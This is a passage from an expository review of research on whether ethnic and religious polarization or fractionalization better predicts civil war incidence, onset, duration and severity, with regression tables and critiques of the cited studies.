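|---|---|---|
| PRIO, 25 deaths in a year | 2.05 | 2.41 |
| PRIO, 25 in a year and 1,000 in total | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| PRIO, 1,000 deaths in a year | 2.33 | 2.16 |
| Doyle and Sambanis | 2.31 | 2.76 |
| Fearon and Laitin | 1.95 | 1.97 |

Fractionalization was not significant in any of these. Polarization is only just significant with Fearon and Laitin's definition, so the two pairs of researchers disagree about more than which conflicts count as wars. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol point out that the coefficient rises with the intensity of the conflict in the three PRIO rows, as the theory would predict. But the whole rise is less than 0.3 and the standard errors are around 1, so it could easily be chance.

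Changing the list of ethnic groups made little difference. RQ was significant when calculated from the Soviet atlas (z = 3.33) and from a list compiled by the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues (z = 2.32), while fractionalization calculated from the same lists was not. Collier and Hoeffler also took their ethnic groups from the atlas but found no effect of polarization, so the list of groups cannot explain why the two studies disagree. The remaining possible explanations are the difference between a war starting and a war being under way, the different control variables, and the small number of wars in Collier and Hoeffler's regressions. They also tested polarization in regressions that already contained up to four other measures of diversity, which makes it harder to detect the effect of any one measure.

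In another check, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol used one observation for each of the 90 countries with enough data, recording whether it had a civil war at any time in the forty years. The coefficient of RQ was 3.35 (z = 2.46). When they replaced RQ with fractionalization, the coefficient of fractionalization was 1.50 (z = 1.57). A thirty-year war counts the same as a short one in this check, so it is less likely that a few very long wars produced the main result.

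The result also held when they allowed each region of the world its own level of risk, and when they left out Latin America or Asia. It was weaker when they left out sub-Saharan Africa. RQ was still significant in that sample when it was the only ethnic index (coefficient 2.40, z = 2.60), but when they added fractionalization, its coefficient fell to 1.98 and was no longer significant (z = 1.32).

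Montalvo and Reynal-Querol answer that fractionalization is not significant in that regression either, so including it only makes the estimate for polarization less precise. This is plausible, because the coefficient barely falls while the standard error rises from about 0.9 to 1.5. The estimate probably becomes less precise because the two indices diverge only at high diversity, and of the 16 countries in their list with an F above 0.80, all but India and the Philippines are in sub-Saharan Africa. Without that region, very few countries remain that can help a regression tell the indices apart.

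Outside Africa, polarized countries were more often at war, but it remains unclear whether polarization predicted war better than fractionalization did. The case for preferring polarization rests heavily on very diverse African countries, such as Tanzania, Kenya and Benin, which had low polarization and no civil war on Collier and Hoeffler's list.

### Religion

A country can be highly fractionalized by ethnicity and highly polarized by religion. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol report that Nigeria's population is 49 percent Christian and 45 percent Muslim. Nigeria's religious RQ is 0.95 if the remaining 6 percent are treated as one group, compared with an ethnic RQ of 0.40. In their simple count, seven of the ten most religiously polarized countries had a civil war, compared with three of the ten most religiously fractionalized.

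The regressions give much weaker support. Neither religious index was significant on its own. When both were included, the coefficient was 3.90 (z = 1.97) for polarization and −4.97 (z = 1.65) for fractionalization, which would mean that more religious diversity makes war less likely at a given level of polarization. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating many groups. They compare Sri Lanka and South Korea, which both have a religious polarization of 0.72. Sri Lanka, with a religious fractionalization of 0.49, had a civil war, and South Korea, with 0.79, did not.

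The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little. Variables that overlap too much for a regression to separate also commonly produce coefficients that are small when estimated separately but large and opposite in sign when estimated together. When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol added the ethnic indices, religious polarization was no longer significant (z = 1.59), but ethnic polarization still was (z = 2.03). They concluded that the religious result depended on which other variables they included, and used only ethnic polarization in the rest of their tests.

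### Comparing countries

The ethnic makeup of a country changes very slowly, and Montalvo and Reynal-Querol use a single RQ score for each country over all forty years. The 846 observations therefore contain at most 138 different values of polarization. They adjusted their standard errors for this, so it does not invalidate the z-statistics, but every result is still a comparison between countries. Fearon and Laitin ran one regression that compared each country only with itself at other times, and had to leave out fractionalization because it hardly varied. They would have had to leave out RQ for the same reason. None of these studies can show what happens to a country when its population becomes more polarized.

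A comparison between countries can also mislead if polarized countries share some other feature that causes war. The controls cover income, population and a few other conditions, and the regional checks cover differences between continents. Other differences between neighbouring countries, such as how colonial governments ruled them or drew their borders, could still explain part of the effect.

Even if the effect is real, nobody could use it to forecast wars accurately. The regression has a pseudo-R² of 0.12 with RQ, 0.10 with ethnic fractionalization in its place, and 0.09 with religious fractionalization, which had no significant effect. Ethnic polarization therefore adds perhaps 0.03 to the fit from income, population and the other controls. With Fearon and Laitin's definition of war, the pseudo-R² rises to 0.25, but mainly because income predicts the wars on their list much better.

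The statistically significant coefficient means that polarized countries were at war more often on average, but there were many exceptions in both directions. Rwanda had a war from 1990 to 1994 that ended in genocide, yet its RQ of 0.40 is below the world average because its Hutu majority was so large. Uganda had an RQ of 0.28 and two wars on Collier and Hoeffler's list. Belgium had no wars on the list, although its RQ of 0.87 was more than twice Rwanda's.

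## Country statistics: group distance and the kind of prize

Belgium is less of an exception if one counts how different its groups are. Dutch and French are both Indo-European languages, so Belgium ranks near the middle of countries on the distance-weighted index P, though near the top on RQ. Rwanda becomes more of an exception because Hutu and Tutsi share a language. Esteban and colleagues tested whether P predicts conflict across many countries, and whether the kind of prize determines which index matters, as the contest model implies.

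### Both indices in one regression

The study covered 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 in five-year periods, for a total of 1,125 observations. The outcome was conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in any year of the period. The study used Fearon's list of groups and nearly the same controls as Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, but also controlled for whether the country had been in conflict in the previous period. This control matters a great deal because conflict in one period multiplied the odds of conflict in the next by about 15.

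The regression included P, F and the Greenberg-Gini index G together, because all three appear in the formula for intensity. The coefficient was 7.39 for P (p = 0.001) and 1.30 for F (p = 0.012). (The p-value is the chance of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the index had no real effect.) The coefficients are not directly comparable, because P runs from 0 to 0.25 and F from 0 to 1. With everything else at its average, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of P raises the chance of conflict from about 13 to 29 percent, and the same move in F raises it from about 12 to 25 percent.

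In this regression, a country's risk rises with either index when the other stays the same, and by similar amounts, so polarization is not simply the better predictor. The gap between the two effects is wider for the largest wars. When Esteban and colleagues counted only conflicts with 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the move in P raised the probability from just under 3 percent to just under 10, and the move in F raised it from about 3 to 6.

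They also listed fifteen countries with close to the median level of fractionalization, in order of polarization. The five least polarized, from the Dominican Republic to Spain, had a total of 23 years of conflict. The five most polarized had 173, but 117 of those were in Myanmar, where several conflicts ran at once and the years of each are counted separately. Sri Lanka and Guatemala account for the other 56, and Kyrgyzstan and Estonia had none.

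The result for F is less secure than the result for P. With population as the only control, the coefficient of F was 2.59. It fell to 1.86 when Esteban and colleagues added past conflict and to 1.13 when they added income, while the coefficient of P stayed between 6 and 8. Much of the raw association between diversity and conflict therefore comes from diverse countries being poor, as Fearon and Laitin had found. For a broader index of unrest that includes strikes, riots and demonstrations, P was significant (p = 0.003) but F was not (p = 0.187).

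But some checks favour F. Without Africa, the coefficient of F doubled to 2.74 (p = 0.001) and that of P fell to 5.36 (p = 0.034). Both remained significant, whereas the 2005 study's case for preferring RQ had depended on African countries. Esteban and colleagues report in their online appendix that, with yearly data and controls similar to Fearon and Laitin's, F was clearly significant (p = 0.001) and P was not quite (p = 0.082), so fractionalization would look like the better predictor from that regression alone.

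### When every language counts as a group

Fearon's list involves judgement about which groups matter, so Esteban and colleagues repeated the analysis with the raw list of languages in *Ethnologue*. They also tried RQ in place of P. The table gives the coefficients, with p-values in brackets. (They used a quarter of RQ, so the coefficients of RQ here are a quarter of the ones they report.)

| Groups | Indices included | P | RQ | F |
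|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | P and F | 7.39 (0.001) | | 1.30 (0.012) |
| Fearon | RQ and F | | 1.78 (0.004) | 0.45 (0.493) |
| Fearon | P, RQ and F | 5.87 (0.009) | 1.28 (0.046) | 0.56 (0.388) |
| *Ethnologue* | P and F | 8.26 (0.001) | | 0.64 (0.130) |
| *Ethnologue* | RQ and F | | 0.27 (0.560) | 0.63 (0.192) |
| *Ethnologue* | P, RQ and F | 9.02 (< 0.001) | −0.38 (0.418) | 0.79 (0.108) |

The second row reproduces the 2005 finding with different groups and nine more years of data. RQ is significant and F is not, and the coefficient of RQ is close to the 2.05 that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found at the same death threshold. F becomes significant only when P replaces RQ.

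A likely reason is that P gives almost no weight to divisions between groups with related languages. F counts those divisions, so it can account for conflicts along them that P can't. RQ counts them too, and F's coefficient falls by more than half when all three indices are in the regression. Some of the apparent effect of fractionalization may therefore come from polarization between groups with related languages.

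With the *Ethnologue* list, only P is significant. RQ treats every pair of languages as equally different, which is reasonable for a short list of major groups but not for a catalogue that separates closely related languages. The following calculation compares three imaginary countries using 4P, which equals RQ when every distance is 1. Related languages in these countries share seven branches of the family tree, as Spanish and Catalan do.

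| Population | F | RQ | 4P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves speaking unrelated languages | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two halves speaking related languages | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Two unrelated halves, each split equally among ten related languages | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

RQ cannot distinguish the first country from the second, although a deep division seems much more likely in the first. P does distinguish them, but it does no better than RQ on the third country, where the speakers of ten related languages might well fight as a single bloc. Each language is still a separate group in the formula, and squaring its small share makes P fall sharply. Including distances therefore corrects for a list that separates sizable but very similar groups, but not for one that divides a large people into many small groups.

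P also depends on the exponent δ in the distance formula. Esteban and colleagues admit that neither their value of 0.05 nor Fearon's 0.5 has a satisfactory justification. At 0.05, two languages that share only the first branch of the tree are just 0.13 apart, so P is close to a measure of polarization between language families.

They argue that peoples whose languages belong to different families have thousands of years of separate history. In a review for *Science* the same year, Esteban and colleagues concede that using distance between languages to measure cultural distance takes them "out on a limb". They accept the imprecision because a recent war could not have changed the family tree of languages.

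With Fearon's groups, the choice of δ makes little difference to how well the regression fits, because his list already leaves out most minor divisions. It matters more for the significance of F. When Esteban and colleagues set δ to 0.5, P remained highly significant but the p-value of F rose to 0.064. With *Ethnologue*'s groups, the fit worsens quickly as δ rises and small differences count for more.

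### Autocracy and oil as proxies for the prize

In the contest model, P should matter when the prize is public and F when it is private. To test this, Esteban and colleagues needed to estimate how public the prize was in each country.

They used autocracy as a proxy for the public prize, reasoning that whoever controls an unconstrained government can impose more on the losers. Each country received a 1 or a 0 on four conditions: weak limits on the executive, autocratic institutions, a lack of political rights and a lack of civil liberties. They averaged the four and multiplied the result by income per head to turn it into a money value. For the private prize they used the value of oil reserves per head. They left diamonds out because, as Esteban and colleagues explain, a carat could be worth anything from $25 to $215 depending on quality, and nobody had good data on quality. The publicness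 of the prize is then

Λ = (autocracy × income) / (autocracy × income + oil)

The main regression contains P and F on their own, as well as the products P × Λ and F × (1 − Λ). If the theory is right and Λ is a good proxy, only the products should matter. In a further regression, Esteban and colleagues multiplied both products by A, an estimate of cohesion from survey answers. They had this estimate for only 53 countries.

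| | Without cohesion | With cohesion (products × A) |
|---|---|---|
| P × Λ | 17.38 (0.001) | 23.25 (0.021) |
| F × (1 − Λ) | 2.53 (0.003) | 4.02 (0.013) |
| P alone | −3.31 (0.424) | −3.01 (0.478) |
| F alone | 0.73 (0.209) | 1.48 (0.131) |
| Countries | 138 | 53 |

These results match the theory's predictions. By the coefficients in the first column, a one-standard-deviation increase in P roughly doubles the odds of conflict where the prize is fully public (Λ = 1) and has no detectable effect where it is fully private. A one-standard-deviation increase in F more than doubles the odds where the prize is fully private and has a small effect, possibly due to chance, where it is fully public.

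The proxies are the weak point. Autocracy is a doubtful measure of a purely public prize, because an autocrat can also hand out jobs, contracts and money. Autocracy may also raise the risk of conflict in other ways, such as by leaving an opposition no peaceful route to power. If that is why polarized autocracies have more conflict, P × Λ will be significant whatever the groups are fighting over. Conflict can also make a government more autocratic. Esteban and colleagues gave each country one score for the whole period to remove short-term swings, but a war that lasted thirty years could still affect the score.

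The formula for Λ also discards a lot of information. A country without oil has a Λ of 1 whether it is slightly or extremely autocratic. A country with oil that meets none of the four conditions has a Λ of 0, no matter how much its reserves are worth per person. Λ averages 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is so large for a number between 0 and 1 that many countries must lie near one end or the other. So the test largely compares autocracies that have little oil with democracies that have some.

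The results hold up fairly well to changes in the index, at least without the cohesion estimate. Both products remained significant when Esteban and colleagues left out each of the four conditions in turn. With cohesion included, the polarization term lost significance when they left out the limits on the executive (p = 0.174) or civil liberties (p = 0.321). The fractionalization terms were weaker than the polarization terms in the *Science* review, where the regressions also allowed for differences between regions and periods. In that review, F × (1 − Λ) had a p-value of 0.097 for armed conflict without cohesion and 0.164 with it.

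In the review, Esteban and colleagues build on the finding that P and F do not matter on their own. They argue that if ancient hatreds caused ethnic wars, polarization should raise the risk even where there is little power to win. They infer that people use ethnicity to restrict political power or wealth to their own side. The estimate for P alone is too imprecise to support this inference, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −11 to 5 and so includes positive effects up to two thirds the size of the original 7.39.

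### Small groups and oil, large groups and power

A country's total oil reserves are a crude measure of what a particular group could win. Morelli and Rohner found that civil wars are more common where the homeland of a geographically concentrated minority is especially rich in resources, so the location of the oil matters as well as the amount. *Groups in conflict* (Mayoral and Ray, 2022) uses the location of oil to test the prize theory on individual ethnic groups.

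In their model, one group decides whether to accept an equal division or fight the rest of society. Suppose the prize is oil money and the group has a tenth of the population. If the burden of fighting rises with the square of effort, the group's chance of winning is 25 percent, and victory gives each member ten times the equal share. After subtracting that burden, war is worth about 1.6 times as much to each member as peace. By the same equations, any group with less than a quarter of the population would rather fight than share equally.

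With a public prize, such as air time for religious or secular programmes, an equal division gives each side half, regardless of its size. A small group therefore benefits greatly from peace, while a large one gets less than it could win by fighting. With the same costs, only a group with more than about 62 percent of the population would fight.

Mayoral and Ray tested these predictions on 1,475 groups in 145 countries between 1960 and 2006. Overall, a group's size had no significant relationship with how often it was in conflict (p = 0.555). But the relationship depended on the prize. Among groups with a lot of oil in their homeland, smaller ones were more often in conflict. The fewer political and civil rights a country allowed, the more its conflicts involved large groups. These two patterns seem to cancel out in the overall result.

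This is better evidence for the theory than the national interactions. Mayoral and Ray compared groups within the same country, so a country's history or climate cannot by itself explain why one of its groups fights and another does not. They also measured rights between 1972 and 1975 and looked only at later conflicts, which makes it less likely that the conflicts caused the lack of rights. When they included national and homeland oil together, only homeland oil significantly changed the effect of group size. That suggests national oil, which Esteban and colleagues used in 2012, was the poorer proxy, and a poor proxy usually makes a real effect harder to find.

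The map of homelands still relies on the Soviet atlas, which shows where people lived around 1960. A lack of rights is also an imprecise measure of what a group could gain from power. The study tests the mechanism behind P and F, which is how a group's size affects its own conflicts, but it does not compare the two indices.

### Evidence on cohesion

In the main regression of Esteban and colleagues, the coefficient on G divided by the population was −4.80. The formula for intensity multiplies this term by 1 − α, where α is cohesion. A negative coefficient would mean that α is above 1, so that people care more about each fellow member's gain than about their own. Esteban and colleagues take the result as a sign that cohesion is very high in civil conflicts and that free riding matters less than economists usually assume.

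The estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level (p = 0.068), and not even then with the *Ethnologue* groups. It is also far too large in magnitude to fit the formula. The coefficient of G/N divided by that of P should equal (1 − α)/α, which is above −1 however cohesive the groups are. Esteban and colleagues measured population in millions, and converting their figures to individuals gives a ratio of about −650,000.

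If the coefficient is not due to chance, something other than cohesion must therefore explain it. One possible explanation is that G/N is large only in countries with very small populations, which seldom reach 25 battle deaths in a year, and the control for population may not fully capture this. G/N was far from significant (p = 0.399) with the broader index of unrest, which has no death threshold.

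The same data support a better argument for cohesion. If everyone were selfish, neither polarization nor fractionalization should affect conflict in a large population. Both do, so people must put some weight on their group's interests, though even slight cohesion would be enough to produce these effects.

The survey estimate A does not settle the question either. It combines answers to six questions in the 2005 World Values Survey, about topics such as helping people nearby, following tradition, and the importance of religion and politics. None of the questions is about loyalty to an ethnic group, which people might feel more strongly because of a war. The scores also barely differ between countries, with an average of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If A were 0.73 everywhere, multiplying P × Λ by it would raise the coefficient from 17.38 to 23.8, close to the reported 23.25. The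 regression with cohesion therefore mostly repeats the earlier test on a smaller sample.

Esteban and colleagues point out that the conflicts they observe are also a selected set. A group has to get its members to contribute before it can fight a war with 25 battle deaths, so the groups in the data have already largely overcome free riding. Groups with equally strong reasons to fight that could not organize do not appear as parties to any conflict. Even a sound estimate of high cohesion among groups at war would not apply to ethnic groups in general.

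## Outbreak, duration and forecasts: what polarization predicts

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's finding for RQ and the main results for P are about incidence, which could be higher in polarized countries because wars start more often there or because they last longer. Incidence also doesn't measure how many people those wars kill.

### New wars and wars already under way

In a comment on the 2005 paper, Gerald Schneider and Nina Wiesehomeier (2006) argued that its result came from counting wars that had already begun. They followed the political scientist Nathaniel Beck, who gave two reasons for studying onset separately. Different factors may start a war and keep it going, and a war in progress is much more likely to continue than a peaceful country is to fall into one.

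They first repeated the 2005 regressions with the same groups, controls and five-year periods, but counted only the periods in which a war began. Israel and Myanmar dropped out because their conflicts began before 1960. They then switched to Fearon's groups and yearly data, and controlled for how many years a country had been at peace. The table gives their coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. Every row covers conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and the rows marked "1,000 in total" include only those that also had at least 1,000 over the whole conflict.

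| Groups and periods | Outcome | RQ | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 groups, five-year | Incidence, 1,000 in total | 2.29 (1.03) | 0.18 (0.92) |
| 2005 groups, five-year | Onset, 1,000 in total | 0.88 (1.05) | 0.87 (1.05) |
| 2005 groups, five-year | Onset, 25 in a year | 0.85 (0.74) | 0.56 (0.72) |
| Fearon's groups, yearly | Incidence, 1,000 in total | 1.85 (0.70) | −0.20 (0.67) |
| Fearon's groups, yearly | Onset, 1,000 in total | 1.06 (0.75) | −0.04 (0.85) |
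| Fearon's groups, yearly | Onset, 25 in a year | 1.05 (0.52) | 0.38 (0.54) |

RQ is significant in both incidence regressions but in only the last of the four onset regressions, where its coefficient is about half the size of the 2005 coefficient. Schneider and Wiesehomeier concluded that diversity helps determine how long wars last but does not cause armed violence.

That conclusion is too strong. The onset results for RQ are weak and imprecise, but they don't show that RQ has no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.88 in the second row runs from about −1.2 to 2.9, which includes both zero and the original 2.29. The last two rows have almost the same coefficient for RQ, and only the final one is significant because small conflicts are more common. (In other models of the same data, Schneider and Wiesehomeier counted 142 onsets at the lower threshold and 71 at the higher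 one.)

If the coefficient of 1.05 is right, a one-standard-deviation increase in RQ (0.24 in the 2005 data) raises the yearly odds of a new conflict by about 29 percent. The 2005 coefficient implies that the same increase in RQ raises the odds of being at war by 73 percent.

Even the smaller effect depends on the model and the list of groups used. Schneider and Wiesehomeier also estimated how long countries stay at peace before a conflict breaks out. They report that polarization raises the risk at the 25-death threshold in these models too, but the estimate in their table is not statistically significant (p is about 0.11). When they used the list of groups that Alesina and colleagues compiled, polarization never had a significant effect on either onset or incidence. They could not reproduce the significant result for incidence that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol had reported with that list,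 and did not know exactly which groups the original study had counted.

They also objected that RQ and F are hard to tell apart in real data. The correlation between the two indices is 0.61 for ethnic groups and 0.95 for religious ones. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.61 between two variables makes their standard errors about 26 percent larger than if they were uncorrelated, which is a minor problem. A correlation of 0.95 makes them more than three times as large, so the objection is decisive only for the religious indices.

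Another problem with the religious scores is that they depend on how religions are grouped. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol counted Christians as one group and syncretic cults, which blend elements of several religions, as another. Schneider and Wiesehomeier separated Protestants from Catholics and did not count the cults. These changes raised the United Kingdom's religious polarization from 0.14 to 0.55 and lowered that of Peru, which had a long Marxist insurgency, from 0.88 to 0.36.

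### The reply with distance-weighted polarization

Esteban and colleagues agreed that outbreak and continuation may have different causes, and gave this as their reason for controlling for conflict in the previous period. The control only partly solves the problem, because it lets the estimated risk be much higher for a country already in conflict, but the regression still assumes that polarization multiplies the odds by the same amount whether a conflict is starting or continuing.

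They therefore ran separate regressions for onset, although the contest model behind P does not explain why groups start fighting. A conflict counted as new if the country had gone at least two, five or eight years without one. The table gives the coefficients, with p-values in brackets.

| Years without conflict | P, Fearon | F, Fearon | P, *Ethnologue* | F, *Ethnologue* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.85 (< 0.001) | 0.94 (0.050) | 8.83 (< 0.001) | 0.39 (0.336) |
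| 5 | 7.41 (< 0.001) | 0.72 (0.139) | 8.84 (< 0.001) | 0.20 (0.602) |
| 8 | 7.26 (< 0.001) | 0.62 (0.204) | 8.71 (< 0.001) | 0.15 (0.702) |

Polarization (P) has about the same coefficient for onset as for incidence, where it was 7.39 with Fearon's groups. If polarization only prolonged conflicts, its coefficient for onset should be close to zero. Fractionalization (F) does worse for onset than for incidence. Esteban and colleagues write that F is still generally significant, but it is significant at the 10 percent level or better in only one of the six regressions.

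Some of their other results also suggest that onset and incidence have different causes. Countries that produce oil or diamonds had about 70 percent higher odds of a new conflict under the two-year definition (p = 0.016), but production had no detectable relationship with incidence.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. RQ's scale is four times as long as P's, so a coefficient of 7.85 for P corresponds to about 1.96 for RQ. This is nearly twice the 1.05 that Schneider and Wiesehomeier found with the same list of groups and the same death threshold, but both estimates are positive and significant. Esteban and colleagues did not test onset at 1,000 total deaths, the threshold the 2005 paper mainly used, and nobody in this exchange showed that polarization predicts the outbreak of wars that large.

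Linguistic distance probably explains part of the gap between 1.96 and 1.05. RQ counts divisions between closely related languages in full, so if few conflicts start along those divisions, including them will weaken the estimate. This is a guess, because Esteban and colleagues did not put RQ in their onset regressions. Their data also continued after 2000, where Schneider and Wiesehomeier's stopped, and they controlled for the Greenberg-Gini index.

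The length of the periods may also matter. When Esteban and colleagues repeated their incidence regression with yearly data ending in 1999, the coefficient of P fell from 7.39 to 4.68, while that of F hardly changed. This is possibly because conflict in one year predicts conflict in the next better than conflict in one five-year period predicts conflict in the next five, which leaves less for the indices to explain. But the yearly regression also covers fewer years than the original, and its outcome is incidence, so it cannot show how much period length affects the results for onset.

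### Longer wars

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2007), in *Ethnic Polarization and the Duration of Civil Wars*, studied whether polarization prolongs wars. They identified 117 conflicts with at least 25 deaths a year in 74 countries between 1960 and 1999, and treated a conflict as over if at least two years of peace followed. The average length was about seven years. Twenty were still going on in 1999, so their full length was unknown.

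Researchers can include unfinished wars by estimating the hazard, which is the chance that a war ends at a given time if it has lasted until then. In the regression with the usual controls, covering 89 of the conflicts, the hazard in a country with an RQ of 1 was 0.19 times that in a country with an RQ of 0 (z = 3.14). A one-standard-deviation increase in RQ is a more realistic comparison, and by the same estimates it makes a war about a third less likely to end in any given year and about 56 percent longer. The median war in an otherwise average country would last 6.7 years instead of 4.3.

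(Montalvo and Reynal-Querol write that moving from an RQ of 0 to 1 doubles the median duration. Their coefficients imply that it increases more than sixfold, although few real comparisons come near to covering that whole range.)

Fractionalization did not predict duration, either alone or alongside RQ. The result for polarization held after allowing for differences between world regions, and in a model that makes no assumption about how a war's chance of ending changes as it goes on. The result was stronger for wars with at least 1,000 deaths, but only 43 of those had complete data.

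Their explanation is that wars continue while both sides think they can win. Neither side knows exactly how many fighters the other can raise, but both learn something about this from each battle. If a small minority has overestimated its strength, a few defeats will correct the mistake. Two equal groups may both have good reason to expect victory, and they will learn little from the early battles. By the usual sampling arithmetic, it takes several dozen times as many battles to recognize the stronger side if it wins 55 percent of them than if it wins 80 percent.

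This is a wartime version of private information, one of Fearon's reasons why bargaining fails. Two evenly matched groups can both be hopeful without making a mistake, so this explanation doesn't assume that rebels are irrational. Collier and his colleagues had instead suggested that rebellions happen, and drag on, because rebels are too optimistic about their chances.

The explanation fits wars in which whole ethnic groups mobilize. It fits insurgencies less well, because guerrillas who hide can keep fighting even when everyone knows the army is stronger. Polarization could still be related to how long insurgencies last, but the cause would have to be different, such as a large minority that shelters and feeds the guerrillas.

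Other research on duration gives ethnicity a smaller or more conditional role. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol report that Fearon (2004) found no effect of fractionalization on duration after accounting for the type of war. They object that he classified wars partly by their length, which biases the comparison. In *Ethnicity, the State, and the Duration of Civil Wars*, Wucherpfennig, Metternich and colleagues (2012) argue that ethnicity's effect on how long wars last depends on how it relates to political institutions, and that ethnicity as such has no effect. RQ cannot capture this, because two countries with identical groups have the same RQ even if one group monopolizes the government in the first country and all groups share it in the second.

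### How much of incidence is duration

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol note that incidence is roughly onset multiplied by duration. This makes it possible to estimate how much of the 2005 result comes from each. With the 2005 groups and the threshold of 25 deaths in a year, a one-standard-deviation increase in RQ has the following effects:

| Outcome | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Odds that a conflict starts in a five-year period | 23% |
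| Length of a conflict | 56% |
| Odds that a conflict is under way in a five-year period | 64% |

On these figures, duration accounts for about two thirds of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. The first two increases multiply to more than the third, which is not surprising because the three regressions use somewhat different samples and controls, and a five-year period counts as a conflict period whether the fighting lasted one year or all five.

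Schneider and Wiesehomeier were therefore probably right that long wars account for much of the 2005 result. The estimated effect on onset is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or larger than the table suggests. The results for P favour a larger effect, at least for small conflicts. So polarization appears to prolong wars and probably also makes small conflicts more likely to start, especially when the groups speak very different languages.

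### Deadlier wars

In the contest model, polarization should also make wars more intense when groups are fighting over power or policy. Most of the country studies cannot test this separately from whether conflict occurs. Esteban and colleagues, for example, graded each period as peace, minor conflict or war with at least 1,000 deaths in a year, and found that both polarization (p < 0.001) and fractionalization (p = 0.006) were associated with a higher grade. But most periods in such data are peaceful, so an index could do well just by predicting which countries have any conflict.

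In *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, Lacina (2006) compared only countries that had wars. She estimated battle deaths in 114 civil wars between 1946 and 2002, each with at least 900 dead. The median war killed about 10,500 people in combat, and the war in Vietnam killed more than 2 million. Because a few enormous wars would otherwise dominate the results, she used the logarithm of deaths as her outcome. She also controlled for how long each war lasted.

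Wars in countries she classed as ethnically polarized had about 63 percent fewer battle deaths than other wars of the same length (p = 0.001). This is the opposite of what the contest model suggests. The difference remained when she left out the Vietnamese, Chinese and Cambodian wars, which were very deadly and took place in fairly homogeneous countries. Fractionalization had no significant effect.

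But Lacina measures polarization with a yes-or-no marker, adapted from Fearon and Laitin, for whether a minority made up at least 8 percent of the population, not with RQ. This mainly compares countries that have a sizable minority with countries that don't, and Lacina interprets the result as a link between ethnic homogeneity and deadly wars. She suggests, after the fact, that when everyone belongs to the same group, fighters cannot easily tell who is on which side and use force more indiscriminately. Her study does not show whether wars between two equal groups are deadlier than wars among many small ones.

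Controlling for duration also excludes any deaths that polarization causes by making wars longer. In Lacina's data, deaths rose almost in proportion to the length of a war. If a one-standard-deviation increase in RQ makes a war 56 percent longer, it should add about 47 percent to the deaths, unless polarized countries also lose fewer people per year of war.

Battle deaths include civilians killed in the fighting but exclude genocide and other one-sided massacres, so the Rwandan genocide does not count towards the severity of Rwanda's war. Lacina notes that genocide in particular may be more closely tied to cultural identity than combat is.

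Civil wars in democracies had fewer than half as many battle deaths as those elsewhere, and wars that began during the Cold War had about 1.8 times as many as later ones. Lacina attributes the Cold War difference to foreign weapons and money being easier to get then. Neither income per head nor the quality of the army predicted how deadly a war became, although low income is one of the best predictors of where wars start.

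These results give little support to Esteban and Ray's argument that polarized societies should have rarer but more destructive wars. The onset studies found the same or higher risk in polarized countries, and the only study here of deaths within wars found fewer deaths there. But the 8 percent marker is a crude measure, so the claim that polarized societies have more destructive wars has not been properly tested.

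### Robustness across models of onset

Researchers can define civil war in several ways, study different years and choose from dozens of possible controls. *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset* (Hegre and Sambanis, 2006) tests which findings hold up across those choices. It re-estimates models of onset with many combinations of variables to see whether the result for each variable depends on which others are included.

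Large populations and low incomes were among the robust predictors. Measures of ethnic difference were robust for lower-level armed conflict but not for civil war. Schneider and Wiesehomeier, using Fearon's groups, likewise found that RQ was significant for conflicts with 25 deaths a year but not for larger ones. The difference between smaller and larger conflicts may partly reflect the smaller number of large wars, since effects on rare events are harder to detect.

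Montalvo and Reynal-Querol give a bleaker account of the analysis in their 2007 paper, writing that only population had a robust effect. They take this as a sign that onset is the wrong outcome for studying the causes of civil war, and point out that random events trigger many wars. That is a good reason to expect modest results from any model of onset, but incidence is not a substitute, because anyone trying to prevent wars still needs to know where new ones are likely.

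### From significance to forecasts

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argued that conflict researchers had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where wars would start. They examined two of the most influential models, those of Fearon and Laitin and of Collier and Hoeffler, and found that a variable's statistical significance was a poor guide to how much it improved the model's predictions.

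In Schneider and Wiesehomeier's yearly data, a conflict with at least 25 deaths began in about 2.8 percent of country-years. Always forecasting peace would be right 97 percent of the time but would miss every outbreak. Their coefficient of 1.05 implies a yearly risk of about 2.2 percent in a country one standard deviation below average polarization (RQ) and 3.6 percent in a country one standard deviation above it, so peace is still much more likely in both.

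A fairer test is whether the index ranks countries correctly. Suppose one picks at random a country-year in which a conflict began and another in which none did, and guesses that the conflict began in the more polarized country. If RQ is roughly normally distributed and other conditions are equal, with a coefficient of 1.05 this guess would be right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even with the 2005 coefficient of 2.29, which is for incidence, it would be right only about 65 percent of the time. An effect this small can be statistically significant in a large sample, but it is not much help in deciding which country to worry about.

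Incidence is far easier to forecast than onset because most countries at war this year were at war last year, not because of polarization. The yearly regressions of Schneider and Wiesehomeier had a pseudo-R² of 0.70 for incidence and 0.10 for the onset of the same wars. The incidence regression controlled for a country's recent history of war and peace. Similarly, when Esteban and colleagues added conflict in the previous period, their pseudo-R² rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and all their later controls together raised it only to 0.40.

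All these figures also measure how well a model fits the data that produced it, which is easier than forecasting. A model with many variables can fit accidents of the past that will not recur. To guard against this, researchers can run out-of-sample tests, in which they estimate the model on some of the data and check its predictions on the rest. Ward and colleagues wanted such tests to become routine, and thought that without them the field would struggle to get beyond naming income and population as the main causes of civil war. The regressions for RQ and P were all fitted to whole samples, so they do not show how much either index would improve a forecast.

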